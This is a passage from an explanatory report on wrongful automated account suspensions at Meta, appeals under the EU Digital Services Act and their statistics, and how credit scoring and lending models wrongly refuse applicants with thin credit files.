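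FACT calls the accusation against her "a calculated form of racist harassment" and blames an automated system with a history of racial bias. The hackers mentioned earlier are a simpler explanation for this ban, but they don't explain why JuneteenthNY had trouble year after year. Perhaps a group preparing for an annual event suddenly posts much more than usual, and an automated system flags the increase, as a spam filter flags a burst of mail from an occasional sender.

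### Who gets to talk to a person

An ordinary user who loses an account without breaking the rules may get no compensation from anyone. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost 20 years of memories when Meta closed her Facebook account and two Instagram accounts, which she discovered on 24 September 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post based on reports by the Canadian Press and CBC News, says she stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of submitting the appeal, she learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again. She could reach only AI chatbots. Meta said her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

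According to Notebookcheck, Meta said in March that humans would keep the leading role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account suspensions. Ault's experience and many of the comments to the Board are hard to reconcile with that. A person could conceivably have read her appeal in those few minutes, but nobody told her that one had.

Users can pay for help through Meta Verified, a subscription that includes "24/7 access to email or chat agent support". People who had lost their accounts told the Board that they opened new ones just to buy it and got no meaningful help. Some then lost the new accounts for breaking the rule against returning after a ban. The Thai commenter reached a human but got only copied and pasted replies, and described this as paying for meaningless messages. The subscription seems to give users access to agents who can't or won't reverse the decision.

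Publicity worked better for Rodney, but only when it came from a large newspaper. FACT's newsletter had described her case in May without any visible effect. A national newspaper can cover only a few such cases.

Politicians got the fastest help. On 10 October 2026, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors and, according to *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (Morales, 2026), admitted shutting down Lula's ads for an hour. It also said that about 70% of the measures on his accounts followed court orders. Five days after the complaint, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day.

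Meta told Brazil's electoral court on 20 October that a person would now review any automatic block or limit on a presidential campaign's ad account within two hours (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*). The court had ordered this review, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026).

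The promise was one of 17 measures in Meta's filing, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Electoral prosecutors replied that Meta still hadn't fully complied, partly because it hadn't explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. By early November, after Lula had won the 25 October runoff, the court hadn't decided whether to fine Meta.

The campaigns' case was urgent because the runoff was days away, and a later apology could not have made up for advertising that voters never saw. But Juneteenth also has a fixed date. Unlike Rodney and Ault, the campaigns also had a court willing to fine Meta every day until it complied. The Los Angeles business owner mentioned earlier waited 155 days to get an account back.

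Other Brazilians lost access at the same time. In mid-October, Melo (2026) reported in *A Meta está barrando conteúdos políticos nas eleições, mas deixando robôs agirem* that the group CTRL+Z had counted more than a thousand restrictions and bans on Meta's platforms that month. Some of these may have been justified. EconoTimes describes a clearer case of a rule affecting smaller organisations it wasn't aimed at. Meta's systems couldn't separate election ads, which Brazil restricts, from ads about social issues, so some charities and news outlets couldn't advertise on those subjects until after the runoff. Their unpaid posts were unaffected.

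Offering everyone a quick human review would cost much more than offering it to two campaigns, but perhaps less than one might expect. If a reviewer took 15 minutes over each appeal and cost $40 an hour, a million appeals would cost $10 million, or about 0.005% of the $201 billion in revenue that Meta reported for 2025. The weak point in this estimate is the number of appeals, because spammers and scammers would also ask for a human and can automate their requests. The queue could grow until honest users waited months. Meta would need a way to make appeals harder for abusers without making them harder for Ault.

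### When the account is the income

A ban does the most harm to people who earn their living through the account. In *Banned from Instagram with no right of appeal* (Tims, 2025), published in the Guardian's consumer column in July 2025, the mentor of a young Black entrepreneur, RM, describes how RM lost his personal and business accounts over alleged violence and incitement. RM ran a clothing business and a music events business through Instagram and had no website for either. Six days before the ban, he had sold 1,500 tickets to a dance event in London. His business account had about 5,700 followers, and he had neither Hanson's audience nor a campaign's lawyers. The mentor says RM got no notice and no chance to appeal.

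Suppose a small designer and a large retailer each lose Instagram for a month. The designer makes 95% of her $4,000 monthly sales there and loses $3,800. The retailer makes 5% of its $400,000 there and loses $20,000. A platform that ranked cases only by money lost would help the retailer first, even though the retailer still has $380,000 in sales and the designer has $200 and may miss her rent.

Gig workers, such as drivers and couriers who find work through an app, are in a similar position to the designer. They lose their job when the platform deactivates their account. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025), and some of those who had lost their accounts were later cleared of wrongdoing. Getting an account back doesn't make up for the shifts they missed. Deactivation does less harm to workers who can switch to another app, which is easier in a big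 city with several than in a small town with one.

Sellers and video creators can sometimes switch platforms too, but their customers don't automatically follow. Sellers usually start again without reviews, and influencers start without followers. Restored accounts can also be banned again. The Times described an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned days later for copyright, and then restored a second time.

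People can reduce the risk by downloading their data and keeping customers' contact details somewhere else, as Notebookcheck advises. This only works if they do it before the ban, and it takes time that a one-person business may not have.

### Do some groups lose accounts more often?

These cases show how severe a wrongful ban can be for someone with little money or influence. Evidence that such people are wrongly banned more often is harder to find. The most relevant finding comes from Facebook's own researchers, who found in 2019 that Instagram's automated system was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black than those of users who appeared white, according to FACT, which cites a 2020 NBC News report. FACT adds that the company told the researchers to stop studying race and then introduced a revised tool without testing it for racial bias.

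The 50% figure covers all disabled accounts, including those that deserved it, so it isn't a comparison of false positive rates. In the example from the start of the report, 1% of accounts are abusive, and the system disables 90% of those and 1% of innocent accounts, or 1.89% of all accounts. Suppose it disables 50% more in another group, or about 2.84%, and catches abusers equally well in both. If both groups contain the same share of abusers, the system wrongly disables 1.95% of innocent accounts in the second group, nearly twice the rate in the first. If it instead treats innocent people in both groups alike, about 2.1% of accounts in the second group must be abusive, more than double the share in the first. The 50% figure is consistent with either explanation, or a mixture of the two. Telling them apart would require checking a sample of disabled accounts from each group.

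Campaigners' counts have a different gap, which is that they don't show how common these suspensions are. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* reports that the group Repro Uncensored counted more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts that Meta suspended in one week of November 2026, apparently without any breach of its policies. They included businesses and advocacy organisations around the world. Whether fifty is many or few depends on how many accounts the group was watching and how many similar accounts Meta suspended that week. CTRL+Z's count of a thousand cases in Brazil has the same gap.

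Only Meta can supply the missing totals. The Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule, broken down by region and language. Those figures would show whether Thai speakers, for example, lose accounts more often than English speakers, but not how many of the people who lost accounts had broken no rules.

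## Do appeals show how often platforms are wrong, and do they repair the harm?

Appeals give some evidence of platforms' mistakes, because somebody examines each contested decision again. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets people who lose a post or an account appeal to the platform and to an independent body, and both kinds of appeal produce statistics. These show that platforms have reversed tens of millions of decisions, but not what share of suspensions is wrongful. Some users who win before an independent body never get their account back.

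### From the notice to an outside ruling

A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons that also explains how to challenge the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform. The user can also take the dispute to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, which a national regulator has certified as expert and independent. Ten of these bodies belong to an association called the ODS Network. According to its *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), users can go to a settlement body without complaining to the platform first, and most platforms accept this.

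Appeals Centre Europe, which is certified in Ireland, asks the platform for the disputed post and checks it against the platform's own rules, so it tests whether the exclusion was wrongful. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision for the user.

Rulings by the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies don't bind platforms, which only have to deal with the bodies in good faith. According to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), lawmakers chose this after experts warned that binding rulings could privatise the courts. The platform pays the body's fee whether it wins or loses, and if the user wins, the platform must also cover the user's reasonable expenses. The law lets bodies charge users a small fee, but by September 2026 none of the eleven certified bodies did.

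### How often users win

Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, and *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives 2025 figures for User Rights, a body in Berlin. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors for a company that sells moderation services, so all of them have an interest in the system's success.

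| Who decided | Which cases | Decided for the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platforms | 165 million contested decisions | 30% |
| Outside bodies, first half of 2025 | Closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 cases in which it saw the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | All 10,285 decisions, including 7,378 default decisions | 88% |
| User Rights | Cases with a substantive legal review | 72% |
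| User Rights | All concluded proceedings | 84% |

The two highest figures include rulings that users won because the platform didn't supply the evidence. These default decisions show that the platform failed to cooperate, but not whether the user broke a rule.

The 59% also combines complaints that platforms left up other people's abusive posts with complaints that they wrongly removed the user's own post or suspended the user's account. Most of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe could review were of the first kind, and the Centre sided with the user in 63% of them. It overturned 52% of nearly 600 decisions to remove a user's own post and 35% of fewer than 150 decisions to suspend a user's account. Across removals and suspensions, users won a little under half of about 720 cases.

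### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongfully. Of the 200 innocent people, 100 appeal and 60 win. Of the 800 who did break the rules, 50 appeal and 5 win. The platform overturns 65 of the 150 suspensions appealed, or 43%, although only 20% of all its suspensions were wrongful. The other 140 innocent people are still locked out, because 100 never appealed and 40 lost their appeals.

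The overturn rate is higher than the wrongful share here because innocent people are more likely to appeal, but it can also be lower. An outsider sees only the 1,000 suspensions, 150 appeals and 65 reversals, and those numbers would be the same if 600 suspensions were wrongful and only 100 of those people appealed.

| | Original example | More innocent people, few of whom appeal | Original example, with easier appeals |
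| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful suspensions, out of 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Appeals from innocent people | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Appeals from rule-breakers | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| Appeals won | 65 | 65 | 130 |
| Overturn rate | 43% | 43% | 24% |
| Innocent people still locked out | 140 | 540 | 110 |

In the last column, the platform has made appealing easier, and everyone who appeals has the same chance of winning as before. The platform suspends the same people, and thirty more innocent people get their accounts back, but the overturn rate falls by almost half. A regulator that took the lower rate as evidence of more accurate suspensions would be wrong here. If it penalized high overturn rates, platforms would have a reason to attract hopeless appeals.

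### What the figures can bound

If platforms were right to reverse those 50 million decisions, they made at least 50 million mistakes in two years. The error rate depends on the total number of decisions, including the ones nobody contested. If there were 5 billion, at least 1% were wrong, and if there were 50 billion, at least 0.1% were. Appeals don't set a useful maximum, because any number of the uncontested decisions could be wrong too. The count also combines posts and accounts, so it doesn't set a minimum for suspensions.

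The best evidence on how often platforms wrongly suspend accounts comes from Appeals Centre Europe, and it is very thin. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 14,000 requests to review suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 were within its scope. It saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 of those cases and overturned about 50 suspensions. If those rulings were right, about 50 of the 5,000 suspensions were wrongful and about 100 were justified, but nobody outside the platforms knows whether the rest were justified. The wrongful share of these 5,000 could be anywhere from 1% to 98%.

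The 35% overturn rate doesn't narrow that range much, because the platforms chose which content to send. The true share is higher if they mostly sent posts that clearly broke the rules, and lower if the accounts they could easily look up happened to include more mistakes.

Checking a random sample of decisions avoids this problem because the sample doesn't depend on who complains. Meta used such samples to estimate that about one removal in ten is a mistake, though the estimate doesn't cover suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 55% of the removals it reviewed on Facebook and 47% on Instagram. Both sets of figures can be accurate, since people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. According to the European Commission, the Act requires platforms to publish the error rate of their automated moderation.

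### Why platforms send so little evidence

Platforms never had to answer most of the 14,000 requests about suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take cases that involve hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material, and it rejects requests that lack enough information. Even if Athenia Rodney had lived in Europe, it would have excluded her case on two of these grounds. The Hungarian body has also rejected cases where a hack led to the suspension.

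One of several reasons platforms gave for not sending evidence in eligible cases is that the law doesn't cover the dispute. The Act lets users challenge decisions that a platform bases on the "information" they provided, and some platforms argue that they suspended the account for the user's behaviour instead. The ODS Network reproduces one standard reply in which the platform says the user broke rules on "account integrity and authenticity", names no post, and closes the matter. The association says this argument has excluded thousands of cases.

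The argument has some merit. The ODS Network itself accepts that outside bodies can't review a ban for running fake accounts if the platform relied only on technical signals, or a ban for spreading malware or logging in from a blocked device. In these cases there may be no post to look at, and explaining the signals could help scammers avoid them. The argument is much weaker when a platform suspends someone for collecting too many strikes, since each strike came from a particular post. Impersonation is also hard to separate from information, because impersonators use a name, a picture and posts.

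The line matters a great deal for suspended users because most of the eligible suspensions at Appeals Centre Europe were for alleged breaches of the platforms' account policies. At Meta, those policies include the rule that lets one ban lead to others. If platforms are right about the law, someone who loses a second account because of a mistaken ban on the first may be unable to appeal the second ban to an outside body.

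Platforms also raise privacy concerns about sharing user data with dispute bodies. *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from the platforms' trade association CCIA Europe, points to the EU's data protection law, which limits organisations to the personal data they need for a given purpose. YouTube told reporters that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the safeguards to receive user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and Appeals Centre Europe have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

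Privacy is a weak reason to withhold a post from a reviewer when its author has asked for the review, but a better reason to hesitate over sharing the comment thread, because the other people in it haven't asked for one. The outside bodies still want the thread because it can show that an apparent threat was a joke between friends. They argue that the Act's duty of good faith gives platforms a legal basis for sharing it, and they have asked regulators to confirm this.

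Other obstacles are administrative. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the account, or send the user's profile description instead of the post. According to Eder and colleagues, the Austrian body reported that a complicated process for setting up cooperation with platforms hindered about 44% of its admissible cases. Platforms also have little financial reason to answer, because they owe a fee even if they ignore the request, and ignoring it saves staff time. They don't have to follow the ruling either.

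The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which the European Commission commissioned from outside researchers, concluded in November 2026 that the system is working and developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law and better cooperation. Its five main problem areas include the disputes over eligibility and data, along with fees, informing users, and carrying out rulings.

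### Who appeals

If weaker parties appeal less often, their wrongful suspensions are less likely to be counted or lifted. Appeals Centre Europe breaks its cases down by country, platform and policy, but not by income, age or education, so the evidence on whether weaker parties appeal less is indirect.

Many users don't know that outside bodies exist. The ODS Network describes a platform that, after rejecting a complaint, shows only a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". The link leads to a list of other rights, which includes a link to the Commission's website, where users can choose a body. Another platform's notice of a temporary suspension mentions only customer support. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the complaint and dispute systems of very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and reported serious deficiencies (HateAid,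 2025).

The number of cases against each platform partly reflects how easily users can find the way to appeal, so a platform that hides the link will look better than one that displays it. Courthouse News gave ease of finding the link as one reason Facebook and Instagram made up most of the Appeals Centre's early caseload. In the year to March 2026 they accounted for 82% of eligible disputes, YouTube for 4%, and Pinterest for eight disputes in all.

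Language is a second possible barrier. The Appeals Centre's forms come in seven of the EU's 24 official languages, so Greek and Romanian speakers, for instance, must fill them in using a foreign one. Yet Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia, whose main languages are not among the seven, were all among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. That may only be because a few organisations can account for most of the disputes in a small country. The Slovak association digiQ, for example, sent the Centre many reports of hate speech. We therefore can't tell from these totals whether a Slovak baker who speaks no English is as likely to appeal as a German one.

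Appealing also takes time and some skill. About half the disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe were ineligible, and User Rights turned away 4,281 of 8,749. About half of the User Rights rejections concerned matters it thought the law didn't cover, which users without legal training could hardly be expected to know. The ODS Network says some platforms send an incomplete statement of reasons or block access to the suspended account's information, leaving users without details they may need to complete the form.

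Cost should matter less because the service is free, but platforms see the lack of a fee as a flaw. The idea for the system came partly from a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, in which players simulated content moderation in a game. Players acting as platforms made more accurate decisions when users could appeal to an outside body. But users in the experiment paid a significant fee to complain, and the platform refunded it and paid the outside body only if the complaint succeeded. The body's rulings were also binding.

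Under the version the EU adopted, users have little reason to hold back a hopeless complaint, and a platform pays even for disputes it wins. Sullivan and colleagues, who run a working group for platforms, argue that this rewards quantity over quality. Dispute bodies compete for users, so any that charges a fee loses cases to those that don't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee but never collected it. The Hungarian body charged about ten euros until new rules abolished the fee in March 2026. The official reason was to remove a barrier to access, but Sullivan and colleagues point out that two competing bodies also take disputes in Hungarian.

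The large platforms warned of abuse and rising costs in a paper summarised in MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). The ODS Network replies that its members' cases show no worrying pattern of abuse. Platforms pay the fees that fund the dispute bodies, so both sides have a financial interest. A refundable fee would discourage people who know they broke the rules, but also innocent people who are short of money and can't be sure a reviewer will believe them. Researchers could measure this in Hungary by comparing how many people complained, and how many of them won, before and after the March 2026 change.

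The Commission has partly addressed the difficulty of finding how to appeal. On 30 November 2026 it made commitments from Meta legally binding, which ended the threat of a fine over the provisional findings mentioned earlier. Meta has four months to simplify its internal complaints process and to put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Ströbele Romero notes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) that the problem of unjustified account suspensions remains unsolved.

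### What winning gives back

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision, with a typical range of two weeks to three months. The small designer in the earlier example, who lost $3,800 in sales a month without Instagram, would lose more than $8,000 while waiting 65 days. The Centre says it has since taken steps to work faster.

The effect of a win then depends on the platform. User Rights reports that platforms ended up doing what the body recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases where the body agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Users got what they wanted, whether or not they deserved it, in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

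These figures come from one body and combine suspended users with people who wanted somebody else's post removed. Still, such a wide gap between two platforms, before the same body and under the same law, is hard to explain by the quality of the complaints alone. The gap also casts doubt on the European Commission's statement that outside bodies have been "restoring content and accounts", since those bodies recommend restoration and the platform decides.

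Appeals Centre Europe can't calculate a similar rate, because platforms don't consistently tell it what they did. It usually gives suspended users a default decision, telling the platform to reconsider without finding the user innocent. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week.

The system works best when a platform corrects itself early. User Rights forwards the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform reversed its decision before a ruling. The rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Some platforms that reverse a decision at this stage then refuse to pay the dispute body, arguing that there is no longer a dispute. This gives such bodies a financial reason to prefer slower cases.

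Even a prompt reversal can come too late. The ODS Network describes a user who posted about a candidate on 25 November, six days before an election. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. When the user complained to an outside body, the platform refused to take part because the restriction had ended. Platforms make the same argument about temporary suspensions and about Instagram stories, which disappear after 24 hours. But a strike can outlast the restriction that came with it, so a user who can't challenge an expired three-day suspension may be closer to a permanent ban.

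Restoring an account doesn't bring back the customers and sales lost in the meantime, and the Act's limited right to compensation may not cover those losses.

After a long delay, there may be no account left to restore. Platforms sometimes say data protection law requires them to delete account data after six months. The ODS Network doubts they do this in practice, because strikes often stay on record longer, but it accepts that they may eventually delete everything linked to a permanently suspended account. It wants platforms to keep the evidence for at least 360 days. Otherwise, someone who uses the full six months allowed for an internal complaint could reach an outside body after the platform has deleted the posts that would clear them and the photos and messages they were trying to recover.

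## Why do lenders turn down people who would have repaid?

Lenders turn down people who would have repaid for two main reasons. They reject applicants whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and many of those applicants would repay even when the estimates are accurate. Lenders also make bigger mistakes about people whose credit records contain little information. A reviewer can check a suspended account by looking at what its owner posted, but a refused loan leaves no evidence of whether the applicant would have repaid.

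### From credit file to refusal

American lenders report their customers' repayment records to three credit bureaus, private companies that keep a file on most adults. A scoring company uses a formula to turn each file into a number, usually a FICO score or a VantageScore. The number ranks people by how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024, *Credit Scores*). Payment history accounts for about 35% of the variation in scores, the amount owed for 30%, the length of the record for 15%, and new borrowing and the mix of loan types for 10% each. The law bars scores from using race, sex, salary or occupation, so a pay rise does not directly improve a person's score.

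An automated underwriting system combines the score with information from the application, such as income and other debts, and compares the result with the lender's limits. It refuses applicants who fall outside them and sets a price for the rest. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, describe an American online lender that does all this without human involvement. The lender estimates the share of each loan it will lose, then chooses an interest rate that earns a target return, which is higher for riskier loans.

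A lender that overestimates a borrower's risk can therefore charge too much or refuse the loan. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on a one-year loan of $1,000 that the borrower repays in a single payment. It must charge about 14% interest if it expects to lose 5% of what it is owed, and 20% if it expects to lose 10%. If it wrongly puts a borrower in the riskier group, that borrower pays about $63 too much. If the lender refuses everyone with an expected loss above 9%, it turns that borrower down instead.

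Such limits can be abrupt. The working paper *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation* examines 30 million home-purchase loan applications and finds that refusals jump by 7.5 percentage points once an applicant's debt payments pass 50% of income. The jump appears only with the software of Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, not with that of its rival Freddie Mac. Someone at 51% is barely riskier than someone at 49%, so lenders are refusing some people who are about as safe as others they accept. Borrowers who got a loan with debt payments above 50% of income paid only 0.03 percentage points more in interest, or about $60 a year on a $200,000 loan.

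### How many people have a thin file or none?

The best official figures come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. In June 2025 Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, published estimates for December 2020:

| Credit record | Share of adults | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a score | 87.5% | 225 million |
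| No score, because nothing in the file is recent | 5.9% | 15 million |
| No score, because the file contains too little | 3.9% | 10 million |
| No record at all | 2.7% | 7 million |

About 32 million adults, or one in eight, had no score. The bureau had earlier estimated that 11% of adults had no record in 2010, a figure that was widely quoted. The corrected figure is 5.8%, because the old data left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection. Most of those people were reclassified as unscored, so they were still hard to lend to.

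The largest unscored group is people whose credit files show no recent activity. A retired couple who paid off their mortgage years ago and now pay cash for everything could belong to it, despite never having missed a payment.

People with scores can also have thin files. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise*, count a file as thin if it contains fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. By that measure, a 26-year-old who has paid every bill on time has a thin file, and so does a recent immigrant who borrowed responsibly for decades abroad.

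### Why a vague score hurts good applicants

Suppose two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy. In each, true creditworthiness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One group has long credit files, and its scores capture 80% of the variation in creditworthiness. The other has short files, and its scores capture only 40%.

A sensible lender moves its estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness towards the average, and moves it further when the applicant's score is less reliable. If two applicants' scores both suggest a creditworthiness of 1, the lender might predict 0.8 for the one with a long credit file and 0.4 for the one with a short file, whose score is less reliable. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepts the first applicant and refuses the second.

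The lender's predictions for people with long files have a variance of 0.8, which is a standard deviation of 0.89. A cutoff of 0.5 is 0.56 standard deviations above the average, and 29% of the group clear it. For people with short files, the standard deviation is only 0.63, so the same cutoff is 0.79 standard deviations above the average and 21% clear it. If the lender lowers the cutoff to −0.5, the order flips:

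| | Long files | Short files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Strict cutoff (0.5)** | | |
| Applicants approved | 29% | 21% |
| Good applicants refused | 24% | 54% |
| Bad applicants approved | 8% | 10% |
| **Lenient cutoff (−0.5)** | | |
| Applicants approved | 71% | 79% |
| Good applicants refused | 8% | 10% |
| Bad applicants approved | 24% | 54% |

In this table, a good applicant is one whose true creditworthiness is above the cutoff. Vague scores bunch the lender's predictions around the average, so a short file makes it hard to look much better or worse than average. This makes it hard to get a loan when the cutoff is above the average, but when the cutoff is below it, the lender refuses only people who look unusually bad.

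Approval rates can hide how often good applicants are turned away. With the lenient cutoff, people with short files get more loans, but the good applicants among them are slightly more likely to be turned away because the additional loans go to people who don't meet the lender's standard. With the strict cutoff, the gap in approvals is only 8 percentage points, but the false positive rate for people with short files is more than double the rate for people with long ones.

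### How noisy are real scores?

Blattner and Nelson measured this noise in the American mortgage market. They linked TransUnion credit records for 50 million anonymous consumers to property records and to marketing data that let them estimate race and income. To get around the selective labels problem, they checked whether refused mortgage applicants later fell behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan.

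One study rated the VantageScore by the chance that it ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The VantageScore did 7% worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9% worse for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Differences in credit files, including the number of accounts, past defaults and types of loan, explained about half of the gap in accuracy. The accuracy measure was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Most of the other half of the gap was among people who had never defaulted, possibly because poorer and minority households have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict.

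Blattner and Nelson also tried to close the gap by training a separate model for each group and by giving each group equal weight in a shared model. Neither method made any real difference, because a model can't use information that isn't in the credit file.

Estimating how much mistaken refusals harm applicants requires knowing how risky borderline applicants are. American regulators regularly examine whether banks serve poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more there just before an examination. The extra loans go to people the banks would otherwise have refused, so their repayments show how risky borderline applicants are. Borderline minority borrowers defaulted 6.9% of the time and other borderline borrowers 6.3%. The rates are close, so there's no sign that banks held minority applicants to a harsher standard, which suggests that refusals can be unequal even when lenders aren't prejudiced.

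Blattner and Nelson then built a model of mortgage lending to estimate what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. About 35% of minority applicants got a loan, compared with over 50% of others. Equal precision would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half the gain would come from lenders refusing fewer people who met their standard. The approval rate for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because better scores would also stop some bad loans.

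These results depend on the model's assumptions, including perfect competition among lenders. The estimates for low-income applicants are less reliable because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to them. No policy would make the scores equally precise immediately, so the 8 points are better read as a measure of the problem than as a forecast.

### Missing history or missed payments?

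*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how much thin files matter. It links credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. About 91% of Americans have a credit file by age 30, and the share hardly differs by race, parents' income or hometown. But credit scores differ a great deal, averaging 719 for White people and 621 for Black people in 2020.

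Missed payments explain most of this gap. By age 30, 73% of Black people have had a debt at least 90 days overdue, compared with 36% of White people. The most common debts are phone, television, electricity and gas bills that went to collection. The companies that send these bills usually report only the customers who don't pay, so a missed gas bill can damage a young person's credit file, but paying on time usually doesn't help build one. Bakker and colleagues found that income and wealth explain at most about a third of the differences in missed payments, and that where people grew up matters a lot.

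If people in one group miss more payments, lower scores for that group may be accurate, but they can still lead lenders to refuse a far larger share of the group's good borrowers. Suppose a score sorts people into a safe band, where 10% default, and a risky band, where 50% do, and these rates hold in two towns. In Ashby, 80 of 100 residents are in the safe band, and in Burley only 40 of 100 are. A lender that refuses everyone in the risky band turns away 10 of the 82 people in Ashby who would repay, or 12%. In Burley it turns away 30 of 66, or 45%.

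Real scores follow this pattern. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people. By that measure, the scores understate Black borrowers' risk relative to White borrowers'. But an earlier version of the study, *Credit Access in the United States* (2025), also found that among people who went on to repay equally well, those who were Black or from poor families had lower scores. A lender that applied one cutoff to everyone would wrongly refuse them more often.

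That is stronger evidence for the claim about frequency than any available for email or social media, because it compares people who behaved the same way afterwards. But it covers credit scores, not refusals, and lenders also use other information. Blattner and Nelson estimated that using this information reduces wrongful refusals of disadvantaged applicants, compared with lending on scores alone.

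### Would better models help?

Albanesi and Vamossy trained a machine-learning model on the credit bureau Experian's files for a panel of one million households between 2004 and 2015. They estimate that the conventional score put 41% of consumers in the wrong risk category. The score did worst for "near prime" consumers, who are just below the best categories, misplacing 70% of them compared with 26% of the safest consumers. Among those it classed as "subprime", 22% defaulted about as rarely as people one category above them. Lenders who rely on the score would charge those people too much or turn them away.

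On the same scale as before, their model scored about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the conventional score, and the improvement was largest for young, poor and minority consumers. The model gave length of credit history about half as much weight as the conventional score did, which helped people with short histories.

This contradicts Blattner and Nelson, who found that better models didn't help. The difference may be partly because Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file, including many people who would never apply for a mortgage. Albanesi and Vamossy also had to infer race from postcodes alone. Bakker and colleagues found that this method had hidden racial differences in the VantageScore's accuracy, so the results for minority consumers are less certain than those for young or poor ones.

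*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) reached a gloomier conclusion about mortgages. Replacing a traditional default model with machine learning was less likely to benefit Black and Hispanic borrowers than others, and the paper's market model predicted wider gaps in interest rates both between and within groups. This was mainly because machine learning fits complicated patterns more closely, rather than because it works out people's race from other data.

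A more precise model separates people whom a cruder one lumps together, and whether more of them get loans depends on the cutoff. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 12%. A crude model estimates a group's risk at 10%, so the lender accepts everyone in it. A better model estimates 4% for half the group and 16% for the other half, so the lender now refuses the riskier half. If the crude model had estimated 18% for the whole group and the better one 8% for half and 28% for the rest, the safer half would gain loans. Within a group, the people who lose loans are often those whose risk the crude model underestimated.

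Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 loans made in 2019 by a lender that already uses machine learning. If a lender judges risk correctly, its loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, so women were paying too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, less than loans to White, Hispanic or Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers were paying too little for their risk. The researchers traced both gaps to errors in estimated risk, using a model they trained on the lender's data. They could fix the errors by giving the model each applicant's race and gender, but American law forbids lenders to do that.

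The profit figures cover only loans the company made. If its approval decisions contain the same errors, it also turned away some women who were safer than men it accepted.

### Language models as loan officers

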